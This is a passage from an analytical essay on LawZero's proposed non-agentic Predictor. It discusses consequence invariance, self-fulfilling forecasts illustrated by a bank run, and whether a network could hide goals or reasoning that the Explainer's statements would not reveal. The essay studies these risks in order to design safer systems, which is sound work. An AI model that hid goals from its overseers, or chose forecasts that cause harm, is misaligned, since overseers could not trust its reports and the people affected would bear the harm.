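It also measures danger by the posterior, so it misses hazards that don't show up in the data. Finally, Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that even the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, because many releases that each look acceptable could together cause serious harm.

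### The same predictor with a different history

In these definitions, a predictor is a function from questions to probabilities. A network that looks up stored answers and a network that searches internally over hypotheses therefore count as the same predictor if they return the same probabilities. This meets the auditor's requirement that the classification not depend on the method of calculation. It also means that consequence invariance is compatible with internal optimization and can't be used to detect it.

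Two identical programs can differ in whether they satisfy consequence invariance, because it depends on how they were trained. Suppose two developers each train 100 theory-finders for the lock. One releases the program that best fits the recorded wear. The other gives all 100 to burglars for a week and keeps the one whose users open the most boxes. Both may end up with the same program, but only the second developer has violated consequence invariance. The causal test for agents is run on the finished program and would give the same result for both, so an auditor checking for consequence invariance needs the training records.

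Bengio and colleagues separately respond to the worry about internal optimizers by arguing that a dangerous one would have to reveal its reasoning in the Explainer's statements or misjudge many questions about harm in a coordinated way. They expect training to penalize explanations that don't support their conclusions, and they rely on the safety bound to address coordinated errors. They concede that a network might encode beliefs that it can't express as statements. Protection against goals hidden this way depends on the same unproven values of $R$ and $C$.

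### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the event it is about, which researchers call *performative prediction*. Suppose a Predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 5%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 99%. Both 5% and 99% are self-fulfilling, because each is correct once depositors respond to it.

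A developer who kept the predictor that proved most accurate after release would favour the one that announces 99%. Its expected log loss is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.29 for the one that announces 5%, because a bank that almost certainly fails is easier to predict. Consequence invariance forbids this kind of selection.

Selecting for accuracy can also reward forecasts that aren't self-fulfilling. Suppose announcing a probability $q$ gives the event a probability of $0.1 + 0.5q$. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 20%. Under the quadratic rule, which penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome (0 or 1), the expected penalty is $0.1 + 0.3q$. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 0%, even though the event then has a 10% chance of happening. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows more generally that, under reasonable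 assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling.

LawZero's remedy is to train the Predictor only on *counterfactual queries*. Developers ask how likely the bank would be to fail if the Predictor answered 30%, 60%, and so on, rather than whether it will fail. The correct answer is 5% for the 30% question and 99% for the 60% question. Each question has only one correct answer, so the Predictor has no self-fulfilling forecast to choose.

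Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to these questions is an open problem. Developers see only what follows from the forecast they release, not what would have followed from a different one. If every past forecast was below 50%, the dataset contains no bank runs. A predictor that expects a 5% failure rate whatever the forecast then fits the data perfectly, so training on that data won't correct it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. This helps only if what the Predictor learns from these cases carries over to banks.

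Even if the Predictor's counterfactual answers were accurate, someone would still have to decide which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues assign this decision to the *Scaffold*, ordinary code around the Predictor that follows explicit, audited rules. One such rule is to choose the self-fulfilling answer with the lowest predicted harm, which is 5% in the bank example.

Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences, which is to choose the answer that commits least about the future. If this means the answer closest to 50%, the rule also picks 5% over 99%. But if a run on the bank led to failure only 90% of the time, the rule would pick 90% over 5%, and that prediction would cause the run. A rule can therefore ignore consequences and still be unsafe, so the choice of rule needs an audit as much as the training does.

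*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes publishing a set of probabilities instead of a single probability. It proves that a suitable set always exists, remains consistent after publication, and reduces to a single number when the forecast has no effect on the event.

Sometimes no self-fulfilling forecast exists. Suppose the lock's owner changes the code whenever the published forecast for code 1 is at least 50%, so that code 1 then works only 10% of the time. If the forecast is lower, code 1 works 90% of the time. Every forecast is therefore wrong by at least 40 percentage points.

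Selection can also continue after training ends. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce performative prediction without any gradient passing through outcomes. Customers who keep buying from whichever company had the most accurate forecasts would favour a predictor that causes bank failures over one that prevents them. This can happen even if every training run follows LawZero's rule, so an auditor would also have to examine how customers choose among predictors.

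### Whether hidden goals cost too much

LawZero's researchers have also argued that hidden goals would not survive because they would require too much extra description and computation. They favour a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description, so adding ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would divide the hypothesis's prior probability by 1,024. They add that the Predictor never has enough computing power for exact inference, so any computation it uses for a secret plan makes its predictions worse somewhere else.

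The argument from the prior works best when the system averages over hypotheses. If a hypothesis and a copy with hidden goals fit the data equally well, but the goals add ten bits to the copy's description, the copy gets one part in 1,025 of their combined probability. It can change their averaged forecast by at most about 0.1 percentage points. However, this prior applies to hypotheses about the world, not to the network that approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues treat the distribution of the network's starting weights separately. The ten-bit penalty applies to a goal stored in the weights only if training also favours simple networks.

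A more serious problem with the argument from computing power is that limited resources can favour general-purpose search. Suppose a network must pick the best of 1,024 hypotheses for any of $2^{20}$ possible datasets. Storing every answer takes about 10.5 million bits. A program that scores the hypotheses and keeps the best might take a few thousand bits, but it needs 1,024 evaluations per dataset. Limiting the network's size therefore favours the search, although limiting its running time favours the stored answers.

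Searching for the best explanation is not a hidden goal. But a network with a general search routine could also use it to choose plans by changing only the scores, as with the planner for the lock. A network that forecasts people's behaviour may also need to represent how they plan. In either case, training would already have produced much of the machinery for pursuing a goal because that machinery improves predictions, so adding a goal would require little more.

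The penalty also weakens as computing power grows. LawZero expects more computing power to make the Predictor more accurate, but it would also leave more capacity for planning unrelated to the question.

### Other objections

Some critics say that LawZero draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents. One pointed out that a program that rates chess moves is only a classifier until someone plays the move it rates highest. A defender replied that an agent selects its outputs to achieve a result, so it will change them if people respond differently, while a predictor's outputs depend only on what is true. The reply is right about the theory-finder, which wouldn't compensate for a burglar who set every switch the wrong way.

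The reply doesn't address a user who simply plays the highest-rated move. Together, the program and the user play strong chess, even if the program never took the user into account. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build an agent from an honest Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict the questions the public may ask, for example by blocking requests to predict what an expert chemist would do to make a particular drug.

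Another critic argued that a system can't learn causes without acting, because many causal models can explain the same correlations, so a system that never experiments would fall behind one that does. But a dataset can include experiments that people have already run, and Bengio and colleagues would let people or audited code run new ones. The Predictor would learn from the results only as ordinary records in a later dataset. Bengio and colleagues admit that their safety argument wouldn't cover a Predictor trained on feedback from its own actions. If such training turned out to be much more efficient, developers would have to choose between a better predictor and the safety guarantee.

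A third critic argued that training without feedback from outcomes may produce less agency than ordinary training for the same computing power, but may also need more computing power to reach the same ability, which could restore some of the agency. As an extreme case, the critic suggested drawing a network's weights at random until the loss is low. This method uses no feedback from the world, yet the critic doubted that anyone would consider it safer than ordinary training. Settling the question would take experiments that compare the two kinds of training at equal ability rather than equal computing power.
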